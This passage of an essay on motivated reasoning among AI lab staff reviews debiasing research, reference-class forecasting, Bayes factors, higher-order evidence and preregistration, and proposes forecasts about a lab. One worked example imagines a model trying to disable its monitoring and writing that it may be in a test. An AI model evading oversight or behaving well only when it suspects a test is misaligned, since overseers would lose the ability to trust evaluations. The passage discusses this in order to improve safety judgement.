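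The failed replications don't show that skill protects people from bias. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the habit of producing and favouring arguments for one's own side, and found that people's intelligence had very little relation to how much of this bias they showed. A highly intelligent researcher should therefore expect to be about as biased as other people. She may also be more persuasive, so her errors could do more damage.

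### Considering the opposite

Some simple exercises seem to reduce bias, at least while people are doing them. In the classic experiment, from *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), students who strongly supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The researchers asked some students to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror. They asked others to consider at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. A control group had no special instructions.

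The students who tried to be objective still rated the study they agreed with as the better one and came away with more extreme opinions, while those who considered the opposite did neither. A second experiment, in which students tested an impression of someone's personality, had the same outcome. Giving students materials that made the opposite possibility obvious also worked, without any instruction to think about it.

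In *How to overcome bias* (Mind Hacks, 2017), the psychologist Tom Stafford sees this as good news about human nature, because the students wanted the truth and needed only a method for finding it. That is encouraging for a researcher who wants to be fair. But the students had no money or friendships at stake, and someone reminded them of the method just before they used it. The experiment also measured whether they treated both studies alike, not whether they judged them correctly.

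The more recent *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared asking people to consider the opposite, teaching them about bias, and showing them a message about social norms. It was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before anyone saw the results. People in the control group preferred to read what they agreed with and rated it more highly. Those who saw the social norms message had a weaker preference for reading what they agreed with. If this carries over to labs, colleagues' expectations may affect what a researcher reads as much as any private exercise does.

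### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

The economists who had students bargain over a motorcycle crash also tried to reduce the bias they had found, and Babcock and Loewenstein describe several of these attempts in a 1997 review. In one, the researchers explained the bias to participants before the bargaining and used a short test to check that everyone understood. The explanation didn't bring the two sides' guesses about the judge's award any closer together, but it did make people better at predicting their opponent's guess. They apparently expected the other side to be biased but not themselves, as the blind spot would predict.

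In another attempt, participants wrote an essay arguing their opponent's case as convincingly as they could. This did not help them settle, and if anything their views of a fair settlement moved further apart. The result casts some doubt on steelmanning, which means constructing the best version of a view one rejects. Steelmanning is popular in the AI safety community, and Herd recommends it as a remedy for confirmation bias. One experiment isn't enough to show whether it works, but writing the other side's case may also give people practice at answering it.

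Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff succeeded with a narrower request. They told participants about the bias, explained that it could come from overlooking the weak points in their own case, and asked them to list those weak points. The average gap between the two sides' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,674, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Explaining the bias had not helped by itself, so listing the weak points probably made the difference.

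This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments, and the setting resembles a lab in that each participant stood to gain if one side won. But it comes from one small study of a half-hour negotiation. The researcher could copy the procedure by writing down the weakest points in the argument for release before she gives her advice. She should list specific flaws, such as "the model recognised 30% of the tests", because an admission that the tests "have limitations" would be easy to make and have no effect.

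### Expecting to explain oneself to a stranger

People also think more carefully when they expect to have to justify their conclusions, but only under certain conditions. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability reduces bias most reliably when people learn they will be held accountable before they form an opinion and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, and judge how people reasoned rather than whether it likes their answer.

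In an experiment that Tetlock published in 1983, people read evidence from a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. The evidence they read first normally influenced them too much, but not if they knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict. People who learned this only after reading the evidence were as biased as those who never had to justify anything.

People tend to drift towards their audience's views when they know them, and to look for better defences of a position once they have committed to it. Both conditions often apply to a lab researcher. For example, she knows that her manager hopes to release the model in March, and she meets outside critics only after the company has published its decision. Before she opens the logs, she could arrange to explain her reasoning to a well-informed person whose view of the model she doesn't know. A critic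 of the labs who reports only to other critics has the same problem.

### Training with games and videos

These exercises depend on someone remembering to do them, whereas training aims to change how people think without a reminder. Morewedge and colleagues tested such training in 2015 with computer games and a half-hour video, made for a US intelligence research programme. In the games, players made judgements while investigating a mystery, then learned which biases they had shown and practised avoiding them. The video explained the same biases and gave advice.

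The experiments covered six biases, including confirmation bias and the bias blind spot. Compared with scores before the training, the games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two months or more later, which is a long follow-up for this research. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times. But the tests resembled the training exercises, so people may have learned to recognise a type of question rather than to reason differently at work.

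Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this objection in 2019. They gave a game to 290 graduate business students, who also had to solve a business case in one of their courses. Nobody told the students that the two were connected. In the case, a motor racing team must decide whether to race after a series of engine failures. The data seem to support racing unless someone asks for the missing figures. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers warned about the cold. Students who played the game before solving the case were 29% less likely to choose to race than students who played it afterwards.

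A decision to launch despite warning signs is close to the one the researcher faces, so this is the most relevant evidence that training can transfer. However, the course timetable determined who trained first, so assignment was not strictly random. The students made only one decision and had no personal stake in it, and Morewedge had helped to develop the training. The game also taught them to look for disconfirming evidence, which is a remedy for confirmation bias, but a researcher with $10 million of shares may know which figures to ask for and still not want to ask for them.

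Reviewers have found little other evidence that such training transfers. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet searched the literature in 2021 and found only 12 adequate studies that measured its effects at least two weeks later. Only one of them tested whether it transferred to a different kind of task. They concluded that there was too little evidence that training substantially improves real-life decisions. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2021), in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, also report that teaching people how to reason rarely helps outside the setting where they learned it.

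Cusimano and Lombrozo suggest that people fail to correct their biases partly because they don't always want to be unbiased. In one experiment, participants read about a groom whose own evidence gave him a 70% chance of divorce. They thought he was more justified in believing the chance was zero than in believing it was 70%. Participants in another experiment thought someone deciding whether to start a business should judge the odds objectively, but someone who had already started one should be overconfident.

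A lab employee could easily think the same way. She might feel that she owes her colleagues the benefit of the doubt, or that doubting the company's plan is for people who haven't joined yet. No exercise will help her correct a bias that she regards as loyalty. She can treat her colleagues loyally, but if loyalty influences her estimate of the chance of a disaster, other people bear the risk.

### Techniques from the AI safety community

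Writers in the AI safety community have proposed further techniques, supported mostly by argument. Herd recommends several of them but calls these suggestions speculative.

One way to check for bias is to watch for stopping when the tests come out clean and carrying on when they don't. Yudkowsky calls these **motivated stopping** and **motivated continuation**. Herd suspects that stopping too soon is a major factor in reasoning about complex subjects, partly because people remember the conclusion better than the arguments and so never reopen the question.

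The researcher can check for both by asking, whenever she is about to stop investigating, whether she would also stop if the same amount of evidence pointed the other way. If she spent a day on the logs of a clean test but would have spent a week on those of a failed one, she has a reason to spend longer on the clean one. She has to remember to ask this just when she feels finished, so it would be more reliable to put the question on the form she fills in at the end of each evaluation.

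Another of Yudkowsky's techniques is to leave **a line of retreat**. Before deciding whether an unwelcome claim is true, one imagines in detail how one would live if it were. The aim is to make the thought bearable enough to examine. The researcher might suppose that Anthropic is doing more harm than good, then work out where she could apply for a job, what she could sell, which friends would stay in touch and what she would say to her team. Carlsmith's plan to keep his finances secure makes this exercise easier.

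The nearest experimental evidence comes from research on self-affirmation. Cohen, Aronson and Steele found in 2000 that people who had first written about a value that mattered to them were more open to evidence against their political views. This supports the idea that people reason better when they feel less threatened, but writing about one's values differs from planning a resignation. A vivid plan could even make the researcher's reasoning worse if it reminds her how much she would lose.

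Herd also tries to notice when he feels reluctant to engage with an argument, and to ask himself whether he dislikes the person making it or fears having to change many other beliefs. This can only catch bias that comes with a feeling, such as reluctance.

### Asking whether one would accept the same evidence about a rival lab

A third technique is to imagine that the evidence came from a rival company. It has better support than the others because it closely resembles the instruction that Lord and his colleagues gave their students, which was to imagine that the same study had reached the opposite result. In this technique, the researcher changes the company and keeps the result the same.

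Suppose Anthropic's new model tried to disable its monitoring in 6 of 1,000 test runs. After Anthropic trained it further, the model never tried this in the next 1,000 runs, but in 300 of them it wrote that it might be in a test. The researcher's team concludes that the risk is low, and she is inclined to agree.

She now imagines that OpenAI has published exactly these results and asks her for comments. She writes them down before looking again at her own team's conclusion:

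1. The 300 runs in which the model suspected a test show little about how it behaves otherwise, which leaves 700.
2. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 700 runs this is 0.43%. If customers used the model for a million similar sessions a day, it could try to disable its monitoring about 4,300 times a day without contradicting the test.
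3. The extra training may have taught the model to behave well in this test in particular, so OpenAI should run a new test that the training did not resemble.

She would tell OpenAI that the results were promising but did not justify a release. Yet she was about to accept "low risk" from her own team.

Next she looks for differences between the companies that could justify the different verdicts. Her colleagues being careful people is a poor reason, because OpenAI's staff would say the same about theirs and she wouldn't accept it from them. If Anthropic has also run a second set of tests that the model did not recognise, that is a good reason, and she can check it.

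She can put numbers on her verdicts to see how much of the difference between them is still unexplained. Say she thinks Anthropic's model has a 2% chance of causing a serious incident within a year, and would have said 10% for an OpenAI model with the same results. She estimates that the second set of tests halves the risk. That would lower the OpenAI figure to 5%, leaving the gap between 5% and 2% unexplained.

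The gap could mean that she is too lenient towards Anthropic, too harsh towards OpenAI, or both, so averaging the two figures would be arbitrary. It is better to go back to her three comments and check whether anyone has answered them for Anthropic. The second set of tests may answer the first and third comments, but she needs to know how many runs it included before she can resolve the second.

A researcher may have a legitimate reason to trust Anthropic more, such as a record of reporting its own failures. If so, she should adjust her estimate for it once and state the adjustment. Otherwise it can influence how she reads every log, and she will count it many times without noticing.

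The comparison cannot reveal a bias that she applies to both companies. If everyone she knows works on frontier AI, she may be too lenient towards all the labs. She could then imagine a drug company whose trial found no side effects, although 30% of the patients had guessed which pill they were taking. A critic who dismisses Anthropic's clean result can use the same technique by asking whether they would also dismiss it if it came from a university group they admire.

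She may also fail to imagine her reaction honestly. Once she knows the purpose of the exercise, she can persuade herself that she would have been just as generous to OpenAI. A colleague could make this harder by giving her real test results from several labs with the names removed, though she might recognise her own company's methods.

An experiment that Herd mentions suggests why changing the name might help. Dawson and colleagues asked people to test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. Most people get this puzzle wrong because they don't look for cards that could disprove the rule. About 15% ordinarily chose correctly, compared with about 50% when the rule implied that they might die early and they therefore wanted it to be false. Many people seem able to look for disproof but do so only when they would welcome it. The researcher probably finds it easier to see what is wrong with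 OpenAI's evidence, and changing the name lets her examine her own company's evidence with the same motive to find fault.

### A trial with AI researchers

Listing weaknesses and considering the opposite are the best-supported ways to reduce bias in a single judgement, and both take only a few minutes. The experiments measured their effects within the same session, on legal disputes and on studies of the death penalty. Only the training has shown effects that last for months, mostly on test questions. So a researcher has good reason to use the short exercises for each important judgement, but no reason to think that doing them last year protects her now. Herd guesses that very careful people can cut their biases to about a third of the usual size, but nobody has measured this in AI safety.

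A trial could test lab staff for bias towards their employer by changing only the lab name on safety reports. The organisers would take eight reports on real models and remove identifying details. For each participant, they would randomly label four reports as coming from the participant's own lab and four as coming from a rival. Participants would then estimate the chance that each model had a serious flaw. If staff gave the same reports lower estimates when their own lab's name was on them, the average difference would measure their bias.

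The organisers would also randomly assign each participant to one of three groups. The first would only be asked to be fair, the second would list the weaknesses in each report's argument, and the third would imagine that each report had come from the other company. Under the same statistical assumptions as the study of people before and after they join a lab, each group would again need about 140 people, or 420 in all. More than 1,100 employees of leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so there are enough people to ask, if the labs let them take part.

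The reports should describe models that have since been found to be flawed or sound. Otherwise a technique that made people equally wrong about both companies could look successful. It would also be a bad sign if participants judged every model more harshly but got no better at telling flawed models from sound ones.

Three months later, the organisers would send everyone new reports, this time without instructions. If the bias had returned, training staff once would not be enough, and labs would need to make the exercise part of every release. Comparing staff with a lot of equity to those with little would give a first indication of whether the exercises still work when the answer could cost someone $500,000.

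## How much to discount one's own conclusion: the outside view and the arithmetic

A researcher who has listed the weak points in her case and imagined the same results coming from OpenAI may still have a bias she hasn't found. She can allow for it by trusting her conclusion less. To decide how much less, she can find out how often people in her position have been right, or estimate how likely she would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false.

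### How similar cases turned out

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assembled a team to design a course on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to finish a draft of the textbook. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team finished the book eight years later.

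Fox knew what had happened to the other teams, but his own guess had been as optimistic as his colleagues'. They had all taken an inside view, which means thinking about the plan and the progress so far. Taking an outside view means looking first at how similar cases, called the reference class, turned out, and then at the details of one's own. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers neglect the statistics of the past because they tend to see each problem as unique.

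Kahneman thinks the accuracy of Fox's figures was a fluke. He recommends the outside view because it gives a sensible starting figure, which one can adjust for the details of the case. But people also have to act on the figure, whereas his team discussed Fox's answer for a few minutes and carried on as before.

Most of the evidence on how well the outside view works comes from construction. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects, and his colleagues have found average cost overruns of 40% for railways, 96% for dams and 157% for Olympic Games. In reference-class forecasting, a planner collects similar finished projects, calculates how far each went over budget, and raises the new estimate by a percentage that would have covered the overrun in, say, 80% of them. Britain made the method compulsory for major projects in 2003, according to Park in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure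 investment*. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, according to Flyvbjerg in *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 studies of the method and finds mostly favourable results. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, and it beat two standard methods on a set of 23 construction projects. It offered little to Iceland's road planners, whose forecasts were already good. In Turkey it was most accurate before the design was finished, while statistical methods did better once detailed plans existed. If the same is true of AI safety, the outside view should help a researcher more in judging whether her lab's overall plan will work than in reading a test log.

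Some scholars think that projects overrun mainly because they are complex and hard to predict, not because planners are optimistic. The correction can work in either case, since it relies only on past errors having tended in one direction. Dishonesty is a bigger problem, because a planner who would deliberately skew an estimate could also skew the choice of reference class. Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Delusions of Success*, argues that Kahneman and Lovallo underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get projects started.

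### Choosing the reference class

Nobody seems to have counted how often insiders who judged their own employer's product safe have been right. A lab researcher who wants this figure can get a rough estimate from particular industries, but it depends heavily on which industry she picks and what she counts as a failure.

New medicines are one possible reference class. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues published a study of 222 drugs that US regulators had approved between 2001 and 2010. The companies had presumably judged all of them safe enough to sell. Three were later withdrawn over safety, but 71 were either withdrawn or the subject of a serious new warning. The same data can therefore support very different starting figures:

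| Reference class | How often the insiders were wrong |
|---|---|
| New drugs, counting only withdrawals | 1.4% |
| New drugs, counting serious new warnings too | 32% |
| A lab's last 30 models, none of which caused a catastrophe (an invented record) | 0% so far, but the true rate could be as high as 10% |
| Famous cases such as Challenger, tobacco and the Boeing 737 MAX | 100% |

None of these is clearly the right one. Regulators had also checked the drugs, so the companies' judgement alone was probably less reliable than the first two rows suggest. The 30 earlier models were less capable than the next one, and the danger may grow with capability. The famous cases are known because they ended badly, so they can't be used to estimate how often insiders are wrong.

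An employee who wants to release the model will find the record of earlier models most relevant, while a critic will think of the tobacco industry. Both can give respectable reasons. Cantarelli and colleagues note that a broader reference class contains more cases, but those cases vary more and are less like one's own. They also report that planners resist the outside view by insisting that "our project is different". AI developers can say this with some justification, because their product might outwit the people testing it, which was not a risk with earlier products. Even superforecasters, who have records of unusual accuracy, have underestimated AI progress.

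The term "outside view" can make a weak comparison sound more rigorous than it is. *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people use the term in several senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, that they stop using it. A researcher who says that "the outside view" favours release should at least name the cases she has in mind and say how they turned out.

A researcher can make it harder to pick a convenient reference class by listing three or four before she looks up any results, and by asking a critic of the lab to add one. If the failure rates for these classes range from 1% to 32%, she should report that range. An average would look more precise but would depend on which classes happened to be on the list.

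### What a biased verdict is worth

Whatever starting figure the researcher chooses, she then has to decide how far her own verdict should move it. This depends on how often she would call a safe model safe and how often she would call an unsafe one safe.

Suppose 100 models are safe and 100 are unsafe. An unbiased judge rates 90 of the safe models and 20 of the unsafe ones as safe. A motivated judge, who wants the models to be safe, rates 95 of the safe models and 60 of the unsafe ones as safe.

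| | Unbiased judge | Motivated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models called "safe" | 90 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Unsafe models called "safe" | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Chance that a model called "safe" is safe | 90 of 110, or 82% | 95 of 155, or 61% |
| Chance that a model called "unsafe" is unsafe | 80 of 90, or 89% | 40 of 45, or 89% |

The same calculation works with odds. The Bayes factor of a piece of evidence is the number by which it multiplies the odds of a claim. The unbiased judge's verdict of "safe" has a Bayes factor of 90/20, or 4.5, so it turns even odds into 4.5 to 1. The motivated judge's verdict of "safe" has a factor of 95/60, or about 1.6. Three motivated judges who independently reached that verdict would together give a factor of about 4.0, still less than the 4.5 from one unbiased judge, and the combined factor would be lower if they had influenced one another.

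The motivated judge's unwelcome verdict, "unsafe", is much stronger evidence than her welcome one, with a Bayes factor of 8 (40/5) compared with 1.6 for "safe". But it is no stronger than an "unsafe" from the unbiased judge, which also has a factor of 8 (80/10). In this example, wanting the models to be safe halves both her correct alarms and her false ones, so each alarm is as reliable as before. A motivated judge's alarm is stronger evidence than an unbiased judge's only if her motive prevents a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. That was the assumption in the earlier example of evaluators with equity.

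When most models are safe, a small discount on the chance of safety can mean a large increase in the chance of danger. If 90% of models are safe, a "safe" verdict raises the chance that a model is safe to 98% when it comes from the unbiased judge and 93% when it comes from the motivated one. The chance that the model is dangerous is nearly three times as high with the motivated judge, at 6.6% compared with 2.4%.

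The weak point of this method is the assumption that the motivated judge clears 60% of unsafe models. If she cleared only 30% of them, her verdict of "safe" would raise the probability that a model is safe from 50% to 76%. If she cleared 80%, it would raise it only to 54%. Murrie's and Moore's experiments show that hired experts lean towards their client, but they don't show how often this made the experts wrong. A lab could estimate the figure by secretly giving its evaluators models with known faults and measuring what share they approve.

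### Herd's estimate of the total bias

In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd tries to estimate the bias from psychological research instead. He assigns a Bayes factor to the bias at each stage of reasoning and multiplies these factors, then does the same for the bias people pick up from those they trust. The table gives his figures for four kinds of thinker, with the four social factors multiplied into one column.

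| Kind of thinker | Framing | Selection | Evaluation | Memory | Other people's bias at the same four stages | Total, reduced because biases don't always agree | A belief that deserves 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful debiaser | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.39 | 58% |
| Careful about selecting evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.30 | 69% |
| Typical thinker | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 6.60 | 86% |
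| Motivated, in an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 44.70 | 97% |

Herd seems to have rounded the last three percentages down, since his totals give 70%, 87% and 98%. The difference hardly matters, because he calls the inputs little better than order-of-magnitude estimates.

Only three kinds of input come from measurements. The 1.9 for selecting evidence comes from Hart's meta-analysis. The 1.12 for evaluating evidence comes from studies in which people rated evidence 8–16% more highly when it agreed with their views, and the 1.4 comes from Taber and Lodge's most committed students. The 1.1 for memory is at the high end of mixed results. Herd guessed the framing figures, nearly all the social influence figures, and the reduction for biases that don't always push in the same direction. Herd also assumed that very careful people have about a third of the usual bias. For the typical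 thinker, multiplying only the three measured inputs gives 2.3, which would turn 50% into 70% rather than 86%.

Framing could well matter more than Herd allows. He compares two essays from 2022. Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. Nate Soares listed things that must all go right to avoid one, and put the chance of a catastrophe above 90%. They disagreed about much more than framing, but Herd says that accepting either frame uncritically would move his own estimate much closer to that author's.

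Even the measured inputs are not really Bayes factors. If someone rates a study's quality 4 out of 7 instead of 3.5, we can't infer how far the study moves their beliefs, which might barely change either way. The effect of the bias also depends on how much evidence they read, which is not in the table. If this bias inflated the odds by a factor of 1.12 for each of 20 independent studies, it alone would inflate them by a factor of 9.6 in total.

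The figure for selecting evidence has the same problem. A person who prefers agreeable articles by about two to one might read eight for her view and four against. The four extra articles would multiply her odds by 16 if each deserved a Bayes factor of 2, but only by about 1.5 if each deserved 1.1. If she allowed for how she had chosen them, they might have no effect. Herd also doubts how well this figure fits experts, who usually know the main arguments on both sides.

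The table is therefore more useful for showing how small biases could add up than for deciding how much to correct. Suppose the researcher is 90% sure that Anthropic does more good than harm, and divides her odds of 9 to 1 by one of Herd's totals. Her corrected confidence would be 87% if she is a very careful debiaser, 80% if she is careful only about selecting evidence, 58% if she is typical, and 17% if she is motivated and in an echo chamber. The result depends mostly on which row she thinks she belongs in, and research on the bias blind spot suggests that she will choose one that understates her bias.

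### Whether good reasons still count

These calculations treat the researcher's verdict like a reading from an unreliable instrument. She might object that the logs she read show the model is safe, and that her shares don't change what is in them. Philosophers disagree about how far this objection succeeds.

Higher-order evidence is evidence about how reliable one's reasoning is, rather than about the question itself. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of a doctor who makes a diagnosis and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep has nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient, but he should still be less confident until he has rechecked his thinking.

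Christensen also imagines someone who solves an easy logic puzzle, then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling clear-headed. Christensen thinks the person should become much less confident in his answer, even if he is immune and his reasoning was flawless. He can't argue that he must be immune because his answer is right, since people impaired by the drug would say the same. He has to set aside his original reasons for the answer, at least to some extent. A researcher makes the same mistake if she argues that her shares can't have biased her because the logs clearly show the model is safe.

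Other philosophers reply that good reasons don't stop being good because the person who has them might be impaired. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that people should keep a well-supported belief while accepting that they may have reasoned badly. Thomas Kelly once leaned towards dismissing the doubt altogether, at least when it comes from disagreement with an equally able person.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* tests these views on a pilot who correctly calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is at an altitude where lack of oxygen makes pilots get such calculations wrong half the time. Carrying on over the Pacific without checking would be reckless, which is hard to explain if she should remain just as confident. But setting good reasons aside makes people who reasoned well less accurate.

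A related dispute concerns beliefs that depend on where someone happened to study or work. The philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford graduates of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard graduates tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. It disturbed him that he might accept the distinction because he had studied at Oxford. Someone who had offers from both Anthropic and METR, joined Anthropic, and now finds its plan convincing could have the same worry.

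White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, argues that discovering an irrelevant influence on one's belief is troubling only because it reveals that other intelligent people disagree. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that such an influence can be a reason for doubt even when nobody disagrees, as when a dictator has brainwashed a whole country. If Vavova is right, agreement between a lab's staff and its critics would not be enough to reassure a researcher about a bias they all share.

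Ronald Dworkin, by contrast, thought that someone with good reasons for a belief could simply count it as good luck that their upbringing had inclined them towards it. Vavova objects that this would allow people to ignore even proof that they had been hypnotised. She proposes that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken. The mere possibility of bias isn't enough, because if it were, nobody could be confident of anything.

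Murrie's experiment gives the researcher a reason of this kind, because its finding that professionals lean towards the side that hires them doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's model is safe. But Vavova adds that people cannot generally correct for an influence without knowing how it affected them. The researcher can guess the direction of her bias but not its size. Yarandi (2023) argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that when learning about an influence is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief, it gives a person reason to investigate further.

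The researcher can investigate a test result without settling the philosophical question, by asking a colleague with no ties to the lab to read the same logs. Christensen points out that evidence of one person's impairment need not affect anyone else's confidence. If the puzzle-solver's friend drank a different coffee, the friend can trust her own answer completely, and the colleague can likewise give the logs full weight. The researcher can't hand her broader beliefs about Anthropic to someone else to check, so she has more reason to rely on the discount for those.

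### Correcting too much

In experiments published in 1995, the psychologists Duane Wegener and Richard Petty found that people who try to remove a bias adjust by as much as they believe it affected them, so those who overestimate the effect end up biased in the opposite direction. This is some reason to disagree with Herd, who thinks it is possible to overcompensate for bias but doubts that anyone does.

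Lab staff also have a motive to overcorrect. A researcher whose friends outside Anthropic suspect she has sold out can show her independence by being harsh about its models. If this leads her to call 90 of 100 unsafe models "unsafe", along with 50 of 100 safe ones, she catches 10 more unsafe models than the unbiased judge, who catches 80, but she raises 50 false alarms instead of 10. The chance that a model she calls "unsafe" really is unsafe falls from 89% to 64%, which gives her managers a good reason to take her warnings less seriously.

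Reference-class forecasting has had a similar problem. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Using the method would have prevented some projects that lost money, but it would also have rejected some that were worth building, and overall it would not have improved economic performance. Whether a lab should accept many false alarms to catch one additional dangerous model depends on how bad the danger is. If it decides to accept them, it can openly set a stricter standard for release, without asking evaluators to exaggerate the risk.

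A researcher and her reader can also both correct for the same bias. Suppose she thinks, based on the evidence, that a model is 82% likely to be safe, but reports 61% to allow for her shares. A reader who knows about the shares but not about her correction might apply the same discount again and get 36%. If the reader started at 50%, her favourable report would have lowered their estimate. She can prevent this by giving both figures and explaining the difference.

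She could check whether her discount is the right size by recording her corrected estimates. If she gives many models a 61% chance of being safe and 80% of them prove safe, she is correcting too much, and if only 40% do, she is correcting too little.

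## Writing forecasts and conditions for leaving in advance

Recording estimates helps most when the researcher does it before seeing the results. Scientists call this preregistration, which means recording predictions and methods of analysis in advance, usually in a dated public registry. A lab researcher can do the same with her forecasts about a model and with a list of events that would lead her to object or resign.

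### What a written plan can prevent

Suppose a researcher is about to run a new model 1,000 times and writes down, "If it tries to disable its monitoring in more than 2 runs, I will advise a delay." The model tries in 6. Without the note, she could have decided that 0.6% is low, or that four of the attempts were too weak to count. She can still argue for either, but she has to admit that she is changing the standard or reinterpreting the result. If the note also fixes the number of runs, she can't keep repeating the test until the model passes.

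The note doesn't stop her from choosing a question that favors her view. She could have set the limit at 20 runs, or tested for something she already knew the model wouldn't do. A critic can cheat in the same way by predicting that the lab will report "safety problems" next year, which is almost certain. Both could prevent this by letting someone who disagrees with them choose half the questions.

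### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials had declared their main outcome in a public registry before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

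Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If those scientists had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the 25 might have reported a success.

Kaplan and Irvin say their comparison cannot prove that registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute became more involved in running the trials. Their list of trials gives another reason for doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000, so they can't have registered there before they began. They may still have registered before anyone saw the results.

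By contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. This may be because companies registered their most promising trials first.

In psychology, the largest difference between preregistered and ordinary papers comes from registered reports, which journals accept before the results are known. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Preregistration may explain only part of this gap, because registered reports also stop journals from rejecting papers for disappointing results, and researchers may choose the format for ideas they doubt.

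Ordinary preregistration, without the journal's promise, has a weaker record. Psychologists who matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones found almost the same share of positive results in both, 69% and 68%. In economics, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Studies that had also registered a detailed analysis plan showed fewer signs of it.

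### Whether researchers keep to their plans

Many scientists change their plans without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies in a leading psychology journal against their plans. The researchers had followed the plan completely in two studies and disclosed every change in one. In the other 24, they had made at least one change that they did not fully disclose, most often to the analysis or to the rules for excluding participants. Some of these changes were trivial, and Claesen and colleagues point out that departing from a plan can be the right decision.

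*The Uptake of Preregistration* (Bennett, Blake and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in sports science. Of 134 preregistered papers that stated a hypothesis, 93 (69%) had registered a different one or none. Bennett and colleagues had preregistered their own study, including a prediction that 15–25% of papers in the field would be preregistered. The true figure was 10%, and they reported that they had been wrong.

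In medicine, *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined earlier checks of more than 6,000 studies and estimated that 29–37% had changed a main outcome. Some of those studies may have disclosed the change. Only one of the 89 articles the paper reviewed described an attempt to get such changes corrected.

A lab researcher who writes "I expect the model to be fairly safe" in a private file has done less than most of these scientists. Her plan needs to be detailed enough for someone else to tell whether she followed it, and that person needs to actually check.

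### Forecasts about a lab

She could start with beliefs she already relies on and turn each into a question with a date. Two of the questions below are based on promises in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, and to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it will try not to weaken just because it can't meet them. The probabilities are invented.

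| What she believes | What she forecasts | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is safe to release | Within a year of its release, it will take an unauthorised action that causes at least $1 million of damage | 10% |
| Our tests find the serious problems | By the end of 2027, outside testers will publish a serious flaw that Anthropic's own report on the model missed | 15% |
| We publish what we promise | By the end of 2027, Anthropic will go more than six months without publishing a Risk Report | 5% |
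| We don't lower our goals when they prove hard | By the end of 2027, Anthropic will weaken or drop a goal in its Roadmap | 30% |

The second question needs a judge, because people will disagree about what counts as "serious". When she writes the forecast, she should name a judge who owns no AI shares. They should agree in advance on how to treat a few example cases, such as a flaw that Anthropic fixes within a day.

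Some of a researcher's forecasts may depend on confidential test results. She can still prove when she wrote them by publishing a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if the file is altered. A colleague with access to the results can judge those forecasts. That colleague should count incidents the lab never made public, since otherwise the lab could make her forecasts look more accurate by not disclosing incidents.

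### Scoring an insider and a critic

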